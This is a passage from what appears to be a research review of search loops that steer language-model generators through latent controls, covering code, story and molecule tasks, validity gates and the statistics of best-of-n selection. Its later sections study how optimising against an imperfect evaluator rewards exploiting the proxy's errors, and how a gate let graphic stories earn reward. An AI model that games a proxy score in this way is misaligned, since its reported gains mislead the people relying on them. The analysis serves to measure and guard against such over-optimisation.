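One valid program in five attempts is a lenient standard, though. Without examples, 35.3% of requests met it, so anywhere from 7% to 35% of single attempts could have been valid. For mismatched examples the range is 19% to 96%, so the wrong examples may have reduced validity more than the table suggests. The model had also learned the task from prompts with examples, so some of the drop without them may come from the unfamiliar prompt. A model trained without examples might do better.

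### Requests outside the reachable region

An output is *reachable* if some setting of the control interface produces it reasonably often. Agarwal and colleagues make this precise with a confidence level θ. A sequence s is reachable if at least one code b in the search box gives

P_b(s) ≥ θ.

The threshold is necessary because a language model that samples at random gives every sequence some probability, however small, at every setting. Reachability also puts a floor under the average scores that the surrogate learns. If the best reachable sequence scores f_reach and no sequence scores below f_min, then some code has an average score of at least

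θ·f_reach + (1 − θ)·f_min.

With θ = 0.6, a best reachable score of 0.9 and a minimum of 0, at least one code averages 0.54 or more.

Materzok's code generator reaches only a small, uneven part of the area that the requests cover. A request outside that part usually produces a working program, but away from the requested coordinates, so the loop loses some efficiency but can still score the result. In runs that recorded realised coordinates and let the library grow, Materzok widened the range of requests from 1.5 to 2.5 times the standard scale on each axis, and the median best score hardly changed.

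Stories degraded more easily. Materzok did not explore negative targets on the first story axis because most of the source texts at that end were loosely structured, diary-like prose, and the small model became less coherent when pushed towards them. Within the range Materzok used, a language model judge gave the stories an average degeneration score of 0.09, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, compared with 0.06 or 0.07 for stories from ordinary sampling.

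Forbidden regions can also lie between good ones. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on designing stellarators, a type of fusion device, illustrates this with a C-shaped region in the plane. A point is feasible if its distance from the origin is between 0.85 and 1.15 and it lies outside a wedge on the right-hand side. The points (0, 1) and (0, −1) are both feasible, but the straight line between them runs through the empty middle of the C. A search that blends two good designs can therefore produce an infeasible one. To address this, *CHORD* decodes such in-between points during training and penalises the decoder for any violations, so that a path through the latent space follows the curve of the C.

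### Why a decoder fails far from its data

A decoder learns to handle the points it is trained on, and in a space with many dimensions those points occupy a small region. Fan, Doumont and colleagues (2026) call this the "thin shell" phenomenon in *Search at the Cost of Sampling*. Many generative models start from a vector of d random numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The vector's distance from the origin is nearly always close to √d. For one of their molecule models d is 512, so almost every starting point lies between 20 and 25 units from the origin.

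Suppose the outer loop may set each of the 512 numbers anywhere between −3 and 3. A point chosen uniformly at random from the resulting box lies about 39 units from the origin, far outside the shell. The combination is therefore unlike the inputs the decoder was trained on, even though each number is within a range that contains 99.7% of draws from a standard normal distribution. When Fan and colleagues decoded points at different distances from the origin, those outside the shell produced overexposed, overly sharp images, and those inside it produced images that lacked detail.

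Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato measured the failure in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*. They took latent points from the training data, added about 1%, 10% or 50% noise, and decoded each point 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell as the noise grew. It was lowest for points chosen by a Bayesian optimiser, which suggests that these points lay furthest from the data.

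The decoder also produced a lot of methane at points far from the data. In SMILES, methane is the single letter C, which is by far the most common character in the notation. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato suggest that when the decoder has little information to use, it writes the most likely character and stops. A gate that tests only for correct notation would pass all of this methane.

BOReFT fails in a similar way in the word game. When Agarwal and colleagues extended the search box by one standard deviation of the codes at both ends of every dimension, more than nine in ten proposals repeated an earlier one. The best similarity to new hidden words averaged 0.707, compared with 0.710 for random sampling from the unedited model, so steering no longer helped.

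### Keeping the search near the data

One response is to make the outer loop predict validity as well as the score. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato multiply expected improvement by the estimated probability that a point decodes properly:

EIC(z) = EI(z) × Pr(valid at z).

Suppose a distant point has an expected improvement of 0.030 but only a 5% chance of being valid, and a nearby one has 0.010 and a 90% chance. The products are 0.0015 and 0.009, so the loop picks the nearby point. If no point yet looks likely enough to be valid, the loop chooses by the probability of validity alone.

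The probability comes from a separate neural network, trained on about 117,000 good points and as many bad ones. A point counted as good if more than 20% of its decodings were valid molecules with at least five characters in their notation, which excludes methane. With this constraint, over 80% of the points the search chose gave such molecules, compared with under 5% without it. The average new molecule also scored better on the three test objectives, ranking at the 92nd, 72nd and 79th percentiles of the training data, up from the 36th, 14th and 11th. The advantage in the number of distinct new molecules was much smaller, possibly because the constrained search decoded the same ones repeatedly.

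The network needs no information about the objective to learn which points decode properly. Validity and the objective are separate signals, so a system can train on validity while withholding the score. Materzok's training reward relies on the same separation.

Fan and colleagues instead restrict the search to the shell, a sphere of radius √d. This need not exclude many good designs, because a decoder maps many points to the same molecule. For 99.99% of 20,000 varied molecules, they found a point on the sphere that decoded to the molecule. On a test objective that is easy to exploit, searches free to leave the sphere scored higher by producing long, chemically meaningless carbon chains, while the restricted search returned more plausible molecules. They caution that likely outputs lie on the sphere but the best ones may not, and they advise against the method when the goal is a design very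 unlike the training data.

BOReFT stays near its data through the prior term in its training loss and the box around the learned codes. Agarwal and colleagues prove how the two are connected. The KL divergence between a target's distribution of codes and the shared bell curve includes the term ‖μ‖²/(2σ₀²), where μ is the target's mean code and σ₀ the width of the bell curve. The remaining terms add up to zero or more. If training keeps the divergence below κ, then

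‖μ‖ ≤ σ₀√(2κ).

For example, if σ₀ = 1 and κ = 8, every mean code must be within 4 units of the centre, and the box cannot extend further than that along any dimension.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a tighter region around the codes, an ellipsoid with less than a thousandth of the box's volume. Searches inside it found the hidden word in 10 of 30 runs, compared with 14 of 30 for the box, and repeated themselves more often. Thirty runs are too few to show that the ellipsoid is worse, but there was no sign that the tighter region helped.

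*Trust regions* limit how far the search may move at each step. *Local Latent Space Bayesian Optimization over Structured Inputs* (Maus, Moore and colleagues, 2022) draws a box around the best point so far and chooses the next candidates only from inside it. When the search finds a better point, the box moves there. Its sides halve after a run of failures and double after a run of successes. *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still describes the approach as widely adopted, and counts a step as a success only if it improves on the best score by more than 0.1%.

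So the new candidates are close to a point that has already decoded into something the evaluator could score. That makes failure less likely but does not rule it out, since a small move in latent space can change the molecule a lot. To reduce such jumps, Maus and colleagues retrain the encoder and decoder together with the surrogate whenever the search stalls, so that molecules with similar scores move closer together. The objective then influences the generator's weights and is no longer withheld from the generator.

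A trust region also doesn't keep the search near the training data permanently. The region moves with the best-scoring point, so many small steps can lead far away. On one objective, the method of Maus and colleagues ended with molecules that passed the software's validity check but, in their words, "clearly abandon any notion of reality".

A constraint on the settings cannot replace a check on the output. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) reports an attempt to control images' content by constraining the latent space from which a decoder produces them. The constraint influenced the images, but the decoder introduced distortions, so a finished image might not satisfy the constraint as precisely as its latent representation did.

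### Notations that rule out invalid outputs

Another approach is to choose a notation in which invalid outputs are rare or impossible. Changing a single character in a SMILES string can easily produce a string that describes no molecule. In SELFIES, a newer notation, nearly every sequence of symbols describes a valid molecule. A junction-tree autoencoder achieves much the same by assembling molecules from valid fragments, and a grammar-based autoencoder does so for arithmetic expressions by building in their grammar.

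Maus and colleagues compared a SELFIES model with a junction-tree model. Both had a measured validity of 1.0, but the SELFIES model decoded a molecule in 0.02 seconds instead of 3.14 and reproduced its input accurately 91.3% of the time instead of 76.7%. When they decoded the same point twenty times and scored the results from 0 to 1, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 for the SELFIES model and 0.1 for the junction-tree model, so the SELFIES model gave the surrogate less noisy scores.

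Such a notation guarantees only what its rules cover. The unrealistic molecules in the trust-region experiment came from these same two models, whose outputs were all valid. For Materzok's task, a generator that wrote the 256 cells directly, with every other character blocked, could never return a malformed board. A generator that writes programs still could, because a grammatically correct Python program can crash or return the wrong number of rows.

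### Graphic stories and harder programs

The gate for stories checks the reply's layout and the text's coherence but not its safety, so it let through the graphic text that Materzok occasionally got from extreme story targets. A graphic story that hit its target would have earned more reward than a harmless one that missed. Materzok suggests that the axes may follow mood or genre in the underlying fiction, with the darkest material at their far ends.

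The training procedure made such requests common. Story targets went up to 1.75 times the standard scale on each axis, and the initial example library came mostly from the outer parts of the map. An outer loop could add to the problem if an evaluator gave dark stories higher scores, because the loop would keep returning to that region even though nobody had asked for such content in a prompt. Materzok recommends content filters, a carefully chosen example library, narrower limits on requests and monitoring of the objectives people give the outer loop.

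The high validity figures for code also come from a task that Materzok chose partly because the model could manage it. Materzok first tried several other coding objectives with the same small model and limited GPU memory. On the more realistic ones, validity often fell very low or the reasoning was too long to train on. The small boards in the chosen task kept validity high and replies short.

A strict gate can make a hard task harder to learn. If all seven replies to one of Materzok's training requests fail the gate, they all earn zero and the algorithm has no better reply to favour. With a validity rate of 1%, this would happen for 93% of requests (0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93), and the model would learn nothing from them. A larger model that starts with a higher validity rate would have far fewer such requests.

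## How much the search gains, and how firmly this is shown

When nearly every reply contains a working program, the outer loop's progress depends on which targets it requests. Materzok's loop starts from 1,375 scored programs produced by earlier random requests. It fits a surrogate to them, then repeats one cycle until the budget runs out.

### One query from start to finish

1. The loop picks the target z* with the highest expected improvement, within fixed bounds on each axis.
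2. The retrieval system puts the library examples for z* in the prompt.
3. The generator writes K candidate programs from that prompt.
4. The validity gate discards any that fail.
5. The evaluator runs and scores the boards from the rest.
6. The loop keeps the highest-scoring program, and the encoder computes its realised coordinates.
7. The loop records the score at those coordinates and refits the surrogate.

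Each query is therefore a best-of-K selection within the larger search. The surrogate is fitted only to the selected programs, so it learns to predict the best score among K programs in a region, which is higher than a typical program's score there. The other programs count towards the budget but are left out of the surrogate's data. This looks wasteful, since the encoder could give them coordinates too.

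### What the board score rewards

Materzok calls the score CA++. It rates how a board develops as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update by one fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. The evaluator uses three such rules, called Life, HighLife and Seeds. It runs each one for 64 steps on a 16-by-16 grid, and for 96 steps with the same board in the middle of a 24-by-24 grid. The edges wrap around. Each of the six runs gets a five-part score.

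| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.30 | Average share of cells that flip at each step |
| Patch entropy | 0.25 | How evenly the 512 possible 3-by-3 patterns occur |
| Diversity | 0.20 | Average number of separate clusters of live cells, relative to a quarter of the grid's cells |
| Compression contrast | 0.20 | 2 × min(r, 1 − r), where r is the compressed size of the run's record divided by its full size |
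| Balance | 0.05 | 4ℓ(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the average share of live cells |

CA++ is the average score over the six runs. In an invented example, a run with activity 0.20, patch entropy 0.60, diversity 0.25, compression contrast 0.25 and balance 0.60 scores 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.34.

The scale runs from 0 to 1, but no board can get near 1. The compression term would peak if the record shrank to half its size. But the record is a string of the characters 0 and 1, and a standard compressor shrinks even a random string like this to under a fifth of its length, which keeps the term below 0.4. Materzok doesn't estimate the highest attainable score, so it is hard to judge how much of the possible improvement a rise of 0.01 or 0.02 represents.

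### Recording where the program landed

Materzok compared two ways of updating the surrogate, which recorded each winning score either at the program's realised coordinates or at the requested target. The three settings tested differed in whether the example library grew during the search and in how far out the loop could set its targets. The table gives the median best score over three runs.

| Library grows | Range of requests | Realised, at 2,000 programs | Requested, at 2,000 programs | Realised, at end of run | Requested, at end of run |
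|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2.5 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.382 | 0.373 |
| Yes | 1.5 | 0.379 | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.384 |
| Yes | 2.5 | 0.384 | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.376 |

At 2,000 valid programs, realised coordinates led requested targets in all three settings, which is fairly consistent for so few runs. In the last setting, the three runs with realised coordinates scored between 0.382 and 0.395, and the three with requested targets scored between 0.371 and 0.376. If the choice made no difference, all three runs with realised coordinates would still score above the other three one time in twenty. In the other two settings, the worst run with realised coordinates equalled the best run with requested targets.

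Recording realised coordinates seems to make the search faster, but it may not always lead to a better final result. With the narrower range of requests, the runs that used requested targets had overtaken those that used realised coordinates by the end, with a median score of 0.384 against 0.382 and a best score of 0.389 against 0.384.

Recording a score where the program landed, rather than at the requested point, has an advantage when the two differ. Suppose the loop requests (0.50, 0.20, 0.20) and the best program lands at (0.35, 0.22, 0.10) with a high score. If the loop records that score at the request, the surrogate raises its predictions around a point where no good program has been found. In Materzok's accuracy tests, half of the code requests landed within 0.032 of the target on their worst axis, but a tenth missed by more than 0.102.

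Robotics has the same problem. *Bayesian optimisation under uncertain inputs* (2019) considers a robot that sets out to measure at a chosen spot, ends up elsewhere because of motion errors, and has only an uncertain estimate of where it is. Materzok's loop has the advantage that the encoder computes every program's position exactly.

In searches over a latent space, Chu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inversion-based Latent Bayesian Optimization*, call this the "misalignment problem". An encoder assigns a molecule x to a latent point z, but the decoder may turn z into a different molecule, so the surrogate has a score for z that belongs to something else. Chu and colleagues bound the damage. Let m be the surrogate's prediction, f the true score and p the decoder. Suppose that m(z) is within c of the recorded score f(x), and that x is within a distance γ of what z really decodes to. Then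 at any point z′ within δ of z,

|f(p(z′)) − m(z′)| ≤ c + γL₁ + δ(L₂ + L₃).

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how fast f, m and the decoded score f(p(·)) can change. The term γL₁ comes from misalignment and remains even at z itself, where δ is zero. To reduce it, Chu and colleagues adjust z until it decodes to x, which requires no new measurements. *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* makes the same adjustment and describes misalignment as a recurring failure of latent-space search.

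Even a decoder without this fault can make the surrogate less accurate if it samples at random. Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, point out that one latent code can then produce several molecules with different scores, and a standard Gaussian process must either treat the differences as noise or overfit them. They instead fit the surrogate to features of the molecules. Using realised coordinates is a similar approach, with three numbers per program.

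Realised coordinates don't solve the whole problem, because the loop controls only the request. A surrogate fitted to them predicts how well a program at a given point would score, but not whether the generator can produce a program there. Materzok recommends modelling the generator's errors as well. Even without such a model, a growing library may help, because it stores new programs at their realised coordinates, so a later request for those coordinates can retrieve a successful program as an example. This would fit the ablation, where realised coordinates had their largest advantage at 2,000 programs with a growing library and a wide range of requests.

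### What the search found on the boards

| Source of programs | Valid programs scored | Best CA++ score |
|---|---|---|
| Original library | 188 | 0.371 |
| Random targets | 13,752 | 0.381 |
| Search, median of three runs | 2,000 | 0.384 |
| Search, best of three runs | 2,000 | 0.395 |

The search rows are for the most successful of the six configurations. Its best run beat the library by 0.024 (about 6%) and random targets by 0.014 (about 4%). The median run beat random targets by only 0.003. A 0.08 increase in activity alone would account for the whole gain over the library. The evaluator is deterministic, so 0.395 is the true score of the best run's board, but it is uncertain how often the search would find a board that good.

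The case for the search is stronger because it scored fewer programs. Each of its three runs beat the best random program after scoring 2,000 programs, about a seventh as many as in the random pool, and only 625 of those came after the warm start. A random sample of 2,000 from the pool would have only about a 15% chance of including its top program. But the pool is not a clean control, because it consists of outputs from the generator's training, when requests covered a narrower range and the generator was still changing.

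Materzok's only baseline with a matched budget is the original language model, without reinforcement learning, examples or targets. The search ended with a score well above this baseline's. But the search adds all three as well as an outer loop of Bayesian optimisation, so the comparison can't show how much the outer loop contributed. A more informative control would give the trained generator 2,000 random targets from the same range.

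*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares prompting alone with three evolutionary variants on small control programs for mobile networks. Each method got ten runs of 64 proposals, with the same language model, evaluator and final selection rule. Prompting alone gained little after the first proposals, whereas all three evolutionary variants kept improving. Their additional gain can therefore be credited to the search procedure.

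Such gains are not guaranteed. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple methods against ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary program search, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. The first method, which samples programs independently and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which prompts the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring high scorers, did so on six. The second method is close to a search with a withheld objective, because the model's prompt depends on whether earlier programs ran but not on their scores. However, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the simple methods did worse than evolutionary systems on the three domains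 it tested.

Three runs are also too few to settle which method is best. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods forty times each on five tasks. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between cloud regions, the method with the worst expected score from a single run had the best expected score when the user could keep the best of forty runs. A method whose results vary widely can have a poor average and still produce the best single output. Materzok's 0.395 is a best-of-several score, while the median of 0.384 is closer to the expected score from a single run.

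The experiment also could not have detected over-optimisation, because nothing besides CA++ measures whether the boards got better. If the search had found boards that exploit some quirk of the formula, they would have scored higher, just as better boards would. A larger experiment would not fix this. Materzok did examine how long a board runs under Life before it repeats an earlier state, which the score does not reward. The longest run in the pool lasted 702 steps. But Materzok reports this only for the extreme cases and does not compare high-scoring boards with low-scoring ones.

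### Sweeping the story map

For stories, Materzok tested a fixed grid of targets instead of a search guided by scores. For each of 20 writing prompts, 15 stories were generated from different points on the map. The baseline was the original model, which wrote its 15 stories one after another, with the earlier ones in the prompt and an instruction not to resemble them. GPT-5.1 rated the diversity of the grid's stories at 57.15 out of 100, about 3.1 times the best baseline's 18.45. The grid's stories also overlapped less with each other on automatic measures.

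The difference is large, but the baseline may be unusually weak. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may well imitate the stories in its prompt despite the instruction. The grid also supplies different examples for each story, which could create variety even without accurate steering. Materzok did not test the trained generator with randomly chosen examples, which would have separated the two effects.

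### BOReFT in the word game

Agarwal and colleagues compared BOReFT with several other methods, including some that show the model its scores. In their word game, the evaluator scores a proposed word by how similar its embedding is to that of a hidden word. Five of the ten hidden words were among BOReFT's 3,072 training words. Each hidden word had three runs, and each run started with ten scored words and was limited to 500 evaluations.

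| Method | New words found | Mean best similarity, new words | Training words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 15 | 0.710 | 0 of 15 |
| Search among training words only | 0 of 15 | 0.802 | 15 of 15 |
| MiGrATe | 1 of 15 | 0.798 | 0 of 15 |
| BOPRO | 3 of 15 | 0.846 | 5 of 15 |
| OPRO | 3 of 15 | 0.831 | 7 of 15 |
| BOReFT | 8 of 15 | 0.892 | 6 of 15 |

OPRO and BOPRO put scores in the prompt, and MiGrATe uses them to update the model during the search. BOReFT's generator receives no scores, yet BOReFT found the most new words. It did slightly worse than OPRO on training words.

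BOReFT's lead over OPRO on new words is promising but not conclusive. If the two were equally good and all the runs were independent, a split at least as favourable to BOReFT as 8 against 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the runs cover only five new words. BOReFT's higher average similarity gives some further support.

BOReFT also had the advantage of learning from thousands of words with definitions. To offset this, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned the language model used by the other methods on the same words. BOPRO then found none of the new words, and OPRO found them in two runs. But fine-tuning taught the model to repeat its training words, which can never match a hidden word outside that set, so the baselines had the same data without a good way to use it. The share of OPRO's proposals that were new words fell from 71% to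 21%.

The results also depend on the surrogate's kernel. With the kernel that Agarwal and colleagues adopted, BOReFT found the hidden word in 14 of 30 runs across both sets. With three other kernels it found the word in 8 or 9, slightly below OPRO's total of 10, though it still did better than OPRO on new words with every kernel. The standard kernel, acquisition function and decoding temperature each gave the highest count of new words among the alternatives tested. If Agarwal and colleagues chose these settings using the same ten words, the figure of 8 of 15 is somewhat inflated.

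### BOReFT on molecules

In the molecule task, the search looks for molecules with high predicted activity on three proteins, the dopamine receptor DRD2 and the enzymes GSK3β and JNK3. The evaluators are trained models that return a probability between 0 and 1. The scores don't show whether these predictions hold for real molecules. Each entry gives the mean of the best scores from five runs, followed by the single best score.

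| | DRD2 | GSK3β | JNK3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score allowed in BOReFT's training data | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Random sampling | 0.346 / 0.717 | 0.310 / 0.590 | 0.106 / 0.110 |
| MiGrATe | 0.880 / 1.000 | 0.452 / 0.580 | 0.216 / 0.260 |
| BOPRO | 0.253 / 1.000 | 0.470 / 0.630 | 0.284 / 0.420 |
| OPRO | 0.965 / 1.000 | 0.402 / 0.430 | 0.356 / 0.410 |
| BOReFT | 0.645 / 0.782 | 0.446 / 0.670 | 0.370 / 0.940 |

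The most striking result is the JNK3 molecule that scored 0.940, from a search space built on molecules that scored at most 0.04. The space can therefore contain outputs far better than its training examples. But only one of BOReFT's five runs produced this score. The mean was 0.370, so the other four runs averaged about 0.23. Without its best run, OPRO would average about 0.34, so BOReFT's small lead in the mean depends on a single molecule.

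On GSK3β, BOReFT found the best single molecule but came third on average. On DRD2, it clearly lost to OPRO and MiGrATe. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that training on weak molecules may have kept BOReFT away from the high-scoring ones. Consistent with this, OPRO's mean on DRD2 fell from 0.965 to 0.145 after fine-tuning on the same weak molecules.

### Comparison with stronger models that see the scores

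In these experiments, the methods that show scores to the model used small language models, with about one billion parameters for words and three billion for molecules. Larger models may make better use of the scores, particularly if they can write code to analyse them. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, tested this with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on five kinds of problem, including chip design and molecules. Working as an agent with its past scores and a programming environment, the model beat the best numerical optimiser on four of the five. On the fifth, database tuning, a trust-region form of Bayesian optimisation scored 0.660 and the agent scored 0.525.

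When Chen and colleagues let the language-model agent begin the search and then switched to the trust-region method, the average score was 0.570, compared with 0.569 when the agent ran the whole search and 0.475 when the trust-region method was used alone. Most of the agent's advantage on these tasks therefore came from finding a promising region early.

Apart from the scores, information about the task also helped the agent. On six realistic problems, hiding the names of the task and its variables reduced its average from 0.595 to 0.465. BOReFT's molecule prompts also name the protein, so its model had information about the task even without the scores. Neither Materzok nor Agarwal and colleagues tested their systems against an agent of this kind. Their results show that a search can make progress without showing the model its scores, but not that withholding them improves performance in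 general.

### When a low-dimensional search can succeed

As before, f* is the best score of any output, F(b) is the average score at a code b, and F* is the highest such average in the search box. The *regret* of a search is its shortfall from the best score, f* − F(b). It is the sum of the representational gap, f* − F*, which more queries cannot reduce, and the search gap, F* − F(b).

The maximum size of the representational gap depends on two distances between embeddings. These distances involve a blend of the training targets' embeddings, using any weights, and a blend of their codes with the same weights.

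- The *coverage error* of an output s, ε_cov(s), is the distance from its embedding to the nearest such blend.
- The *interpolation error*, ε_int, is the largest average distance, over all the blends, between the embeddings of the outputs at a blended code and the matching blend of embeddings.

The argument also needs a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the score can differ between similar outputs. If φ(s) is the embedding of s, the condition is

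|f(s) − f(s′)| ≤ L‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

for all outputs s and s′ and some constant L. Then, for any output s,

F* ≥ f(s) − L(ε_cov(s) + ε_int).

The proof starts from the blend nearest to s, which is ε_cov(s) away. Its code lies inside the search box, as every blended code does. The outputs at that code are on average at most ε_int from the blend, so they are on average at most ε_cov(s) + ε_int from s. By the Lipschitz condition, their average score is at most L times this distance below the score of s. If s is the best possible output, the representational gap is therefore at most L(ε_cov(s) + ε_int).

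The condition holds in the word game with L = 1, because the score is a similarity between embeddings. For words outside the training set, the median distance to the nearest training word was 0.59. The median interpolation distance was 0.338, measured in a way that tends to understate ε_int. Used as rough stand-ins, these figures give a guaranteed score for a perfect match of only 1 − 0.59 − 0.338 ≈ 0.07. The best of the ten starting words in each run already averaged a similarity of 0.683, so this guarantee is far too weak to predict how well the searches will do.

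Agarwal and colleagues derive a tighter version of the bound for scores like this one, which uses the loss of similarity instead of the coverage distance. For embeddings of length one, a distance of 0.59 corresponds to a similarity of 1 − 0.59²/2 ≈ 0.83, a loss of 0.17. The guarantee then rises to about 0.49, well below what BOReFT achieved. They describe the original bound as a way to separate two measurable sources of error, and it is more useful for that than for forecasting scores. For example, adding training words reduced the median coverage error from 0.89 to 0.59, and the search also improved.

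A second result concerns the search gap. Let R be the total shortfall from F* over Q queries, and suppose scores range from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best output found scores at least

F* − R/Q − √(log(1/δ)/(2Q)).

For 500 queries and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.055, so bad luck in sampling has little effect. R/Q, the average shortfall of the codes that the loop chooses, is the difficult part. The result does not establish how small R/Q will be, since that depends on how well the surrogate can predict scores from nearby measurements.

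A small set of controls can therefore work well if good outputs lie near blends of the training examples, the generator turns blended codes into blended outputs, and similar outputs have similar scores. The last condition is doubtful on Materzok's map, where high scores occur in small pockets. This may be one reason the search gained so little over random targets there.

When the search space limits the result, changing it can help more than improving the search. Gideoni and colleagues found a clear case in a problem from Fourier analysis, where lower values are better. Starting from a known bound of 0.3523, both of their simple methods and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget.

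## Why selection alone creates optimisation pressure

The argument that an outer loop creates optimisation pressure even when the generator never receives the score has four premises.

1. The evaluator is imperfect. A candidate's proxy score equals its value for the intended goal plus an error, and the error varies between candidates.
2. The outer loop keeps candidates with high proxy scores.
3. A candidate can score high because it serves the goal well or because its error is large, so keeping high scorers shifts the outputs towards both.
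4. Neither the scoring nor the keeping requires the generator to have any information about the score.

If all four conditions hold, the rise in the proxy score overstates the improvement in the goal, even when the model is never shown the score. This becomes over-optimisation only if the goal stops improving or gets worse, which depends on how large the proxy's errors are and where they occur.

### Checking the premises

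Some evaluators have no errors that matter. An evaluator that adds the same bonus to every candidate leaves their ranking unchanged, and in the graph problem that Georgiev and colleagues describe, the number of edges is nearly the whole goal. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares best-of-n selection using a reliable evaluator and a flawed one. With a verifier based on execution, the true score rose steadily to 0.83 as n increased. With a learned verifier, the true score peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 by n = 2,048, although the learned verifier's own scores kept rising.

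Selection is only a problem if it depends on the errors. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives an example from biology in which an analyst picks the marker whose measurements vary most and reports its average. For normally distributed data, the sample variance is independent of the sample average, so this choice does not bias the reported average. An outer loop lacks this protection because it chooses by the same number it reports. Bayesian optimisation makes some requests mainly because the surrogate is uncertain about a region, but it still returns the highest scorer at the end.

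The third premise may not hold if an evaluator marks excellent work too harshly. The selected candidates may then have negative errors on average, so the score understates the improvement. But between two equally good candidates, the loop still keeps the one the evaluator marks more generously.

Best-of-n clearly meets the fourth premise, because the evaluator acts only after the generator has finished. A control interface is a less clear case, because the loop chooses the generator's settings based on earlier scores, and those settings influence what the generator writes. The generator can respond to them without any representation of what the score measures.

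### How much pressure best-of-n applies

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula if no two outputs tie. Rank all the generator's possible outputs by score. A random output's percentile u is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the highest percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and

D_KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

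Beirami and colleagues prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers had long treated it as exact for language models. For the earlier example of a generator whose programs work half the time, the formula gives 0.19 nats at n = 2, while the true divergence is 0.13. As n grows, the formula rises without limit, but the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most double the share of working programs.

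The formula is accurate when the generator rarely repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ = 10⁻⁹ and n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.002 nats. If the generator keeps producing the same few words, as BOReFT does outside its search box, the formula can greatly overestimate the optimisation pressure.

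Another measure is how much information about the evaluator reaches the result. Once the n candidates exist, the evaluator's only influence is on which one the loop returns. There are n possibilities, so the choice passes on at most log₂ n bits, which is 4 bits for 16 candidates and about 10 for 1,000. Russo and Zou turn this into a limit on bias. If each measurement has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and the choice carries I nats of information about the measurements, the average error of the chosen one is at most

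σ√(2I).

Choosing the highest of n measurements uses at most log n nats of information, so the chosen measurement is too high by at most σ√(2 log n) on average. For n = 1,000, this limit is 3.72σ. If the errors are independent and the candidates are equally good, the actual average is 3.24σ.

### Why an adaptive search is harder to measure

According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, if a procedure keeps drawing outputs until one falls in a target set, the KL divergence is −log q, where q is the probability that a single draw falls in the set. If the target outputs have a combined probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the generator's ordinary prompt, returning one of them every time means a divergence of about 69 nats. Best-of-n would need around 10³⁰ samples to do this, which is impractical. A control interface might do it in a few hundred queries if some setting makes those outputs common.

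The divergence of such a search is also hard to define. It is measured from an original distribution, but a generator with adjustable settings has a different distribution for every setting. The experimenter could use the ordinary prompt as the baseline, or a random choice of settings, and the two would give different divergences. The final distribution is hard to obtain too. Because each request depends on earlier scores, the final distribution is an average over every course the search might have taken, and a complete run gives only one sample from it.

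Counting bits has a similar problem. Take a loop that makes 100 queries with eight candidates each. If it only kept the best of the 800, that choice would carry at most 9.6 bits. But the loop also uses each winner to decide where to search next. Even if it received only the identity of each winner, it could gain up to 3 bits per query, or 300 bits in total, and it also receives the scores. The 300 bits are a ceiling on what the winners alone can provide, and a real search probably uses far fewer, but the 9.6-bit limit no longer applies. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews results showing that limits on the information released by earlier steps control the bias in later ones.

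### An example in which half the gain is error

Suppose each candidate's goal value G and error E are independent standard normal variables. The proxy score is P = G + E. Best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest P, and the table gives the averages for that candidate.

| Candidates | KL divergence, nats | Most bits passed on | Proxy score | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
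| 16 | 1.84 | 4.0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 10.0 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 13.3 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

P has a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the selected score averages 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.50. To find the goal value, use the formula for two independent normal variables with mean zero:

E[G | P = p] = p × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)).

The goal and the error have equal variance here, so each makes up half of any score on average. If the error's standard deviation were twice as large, the goal's share would be only one fifth. The output selected by best-of-16 would then have an average score of 3.95 and an average goal value of 0.79.

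The apparent gain is therefore misleading, but the search still helps. A perfect evaluator would have raised the goal to 1.77 with 16 candidates and 3.24 with 1,000, so the error removes about 29% of the possible improvement at each size. The goal keeps rising as n grows, but slowly, gaining only 1.04 between 16 candidates and 1,000. The highest scorer is still the best choice under this proxy, but its expected goal value is half its score.

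### Which failures require the generator's involvement

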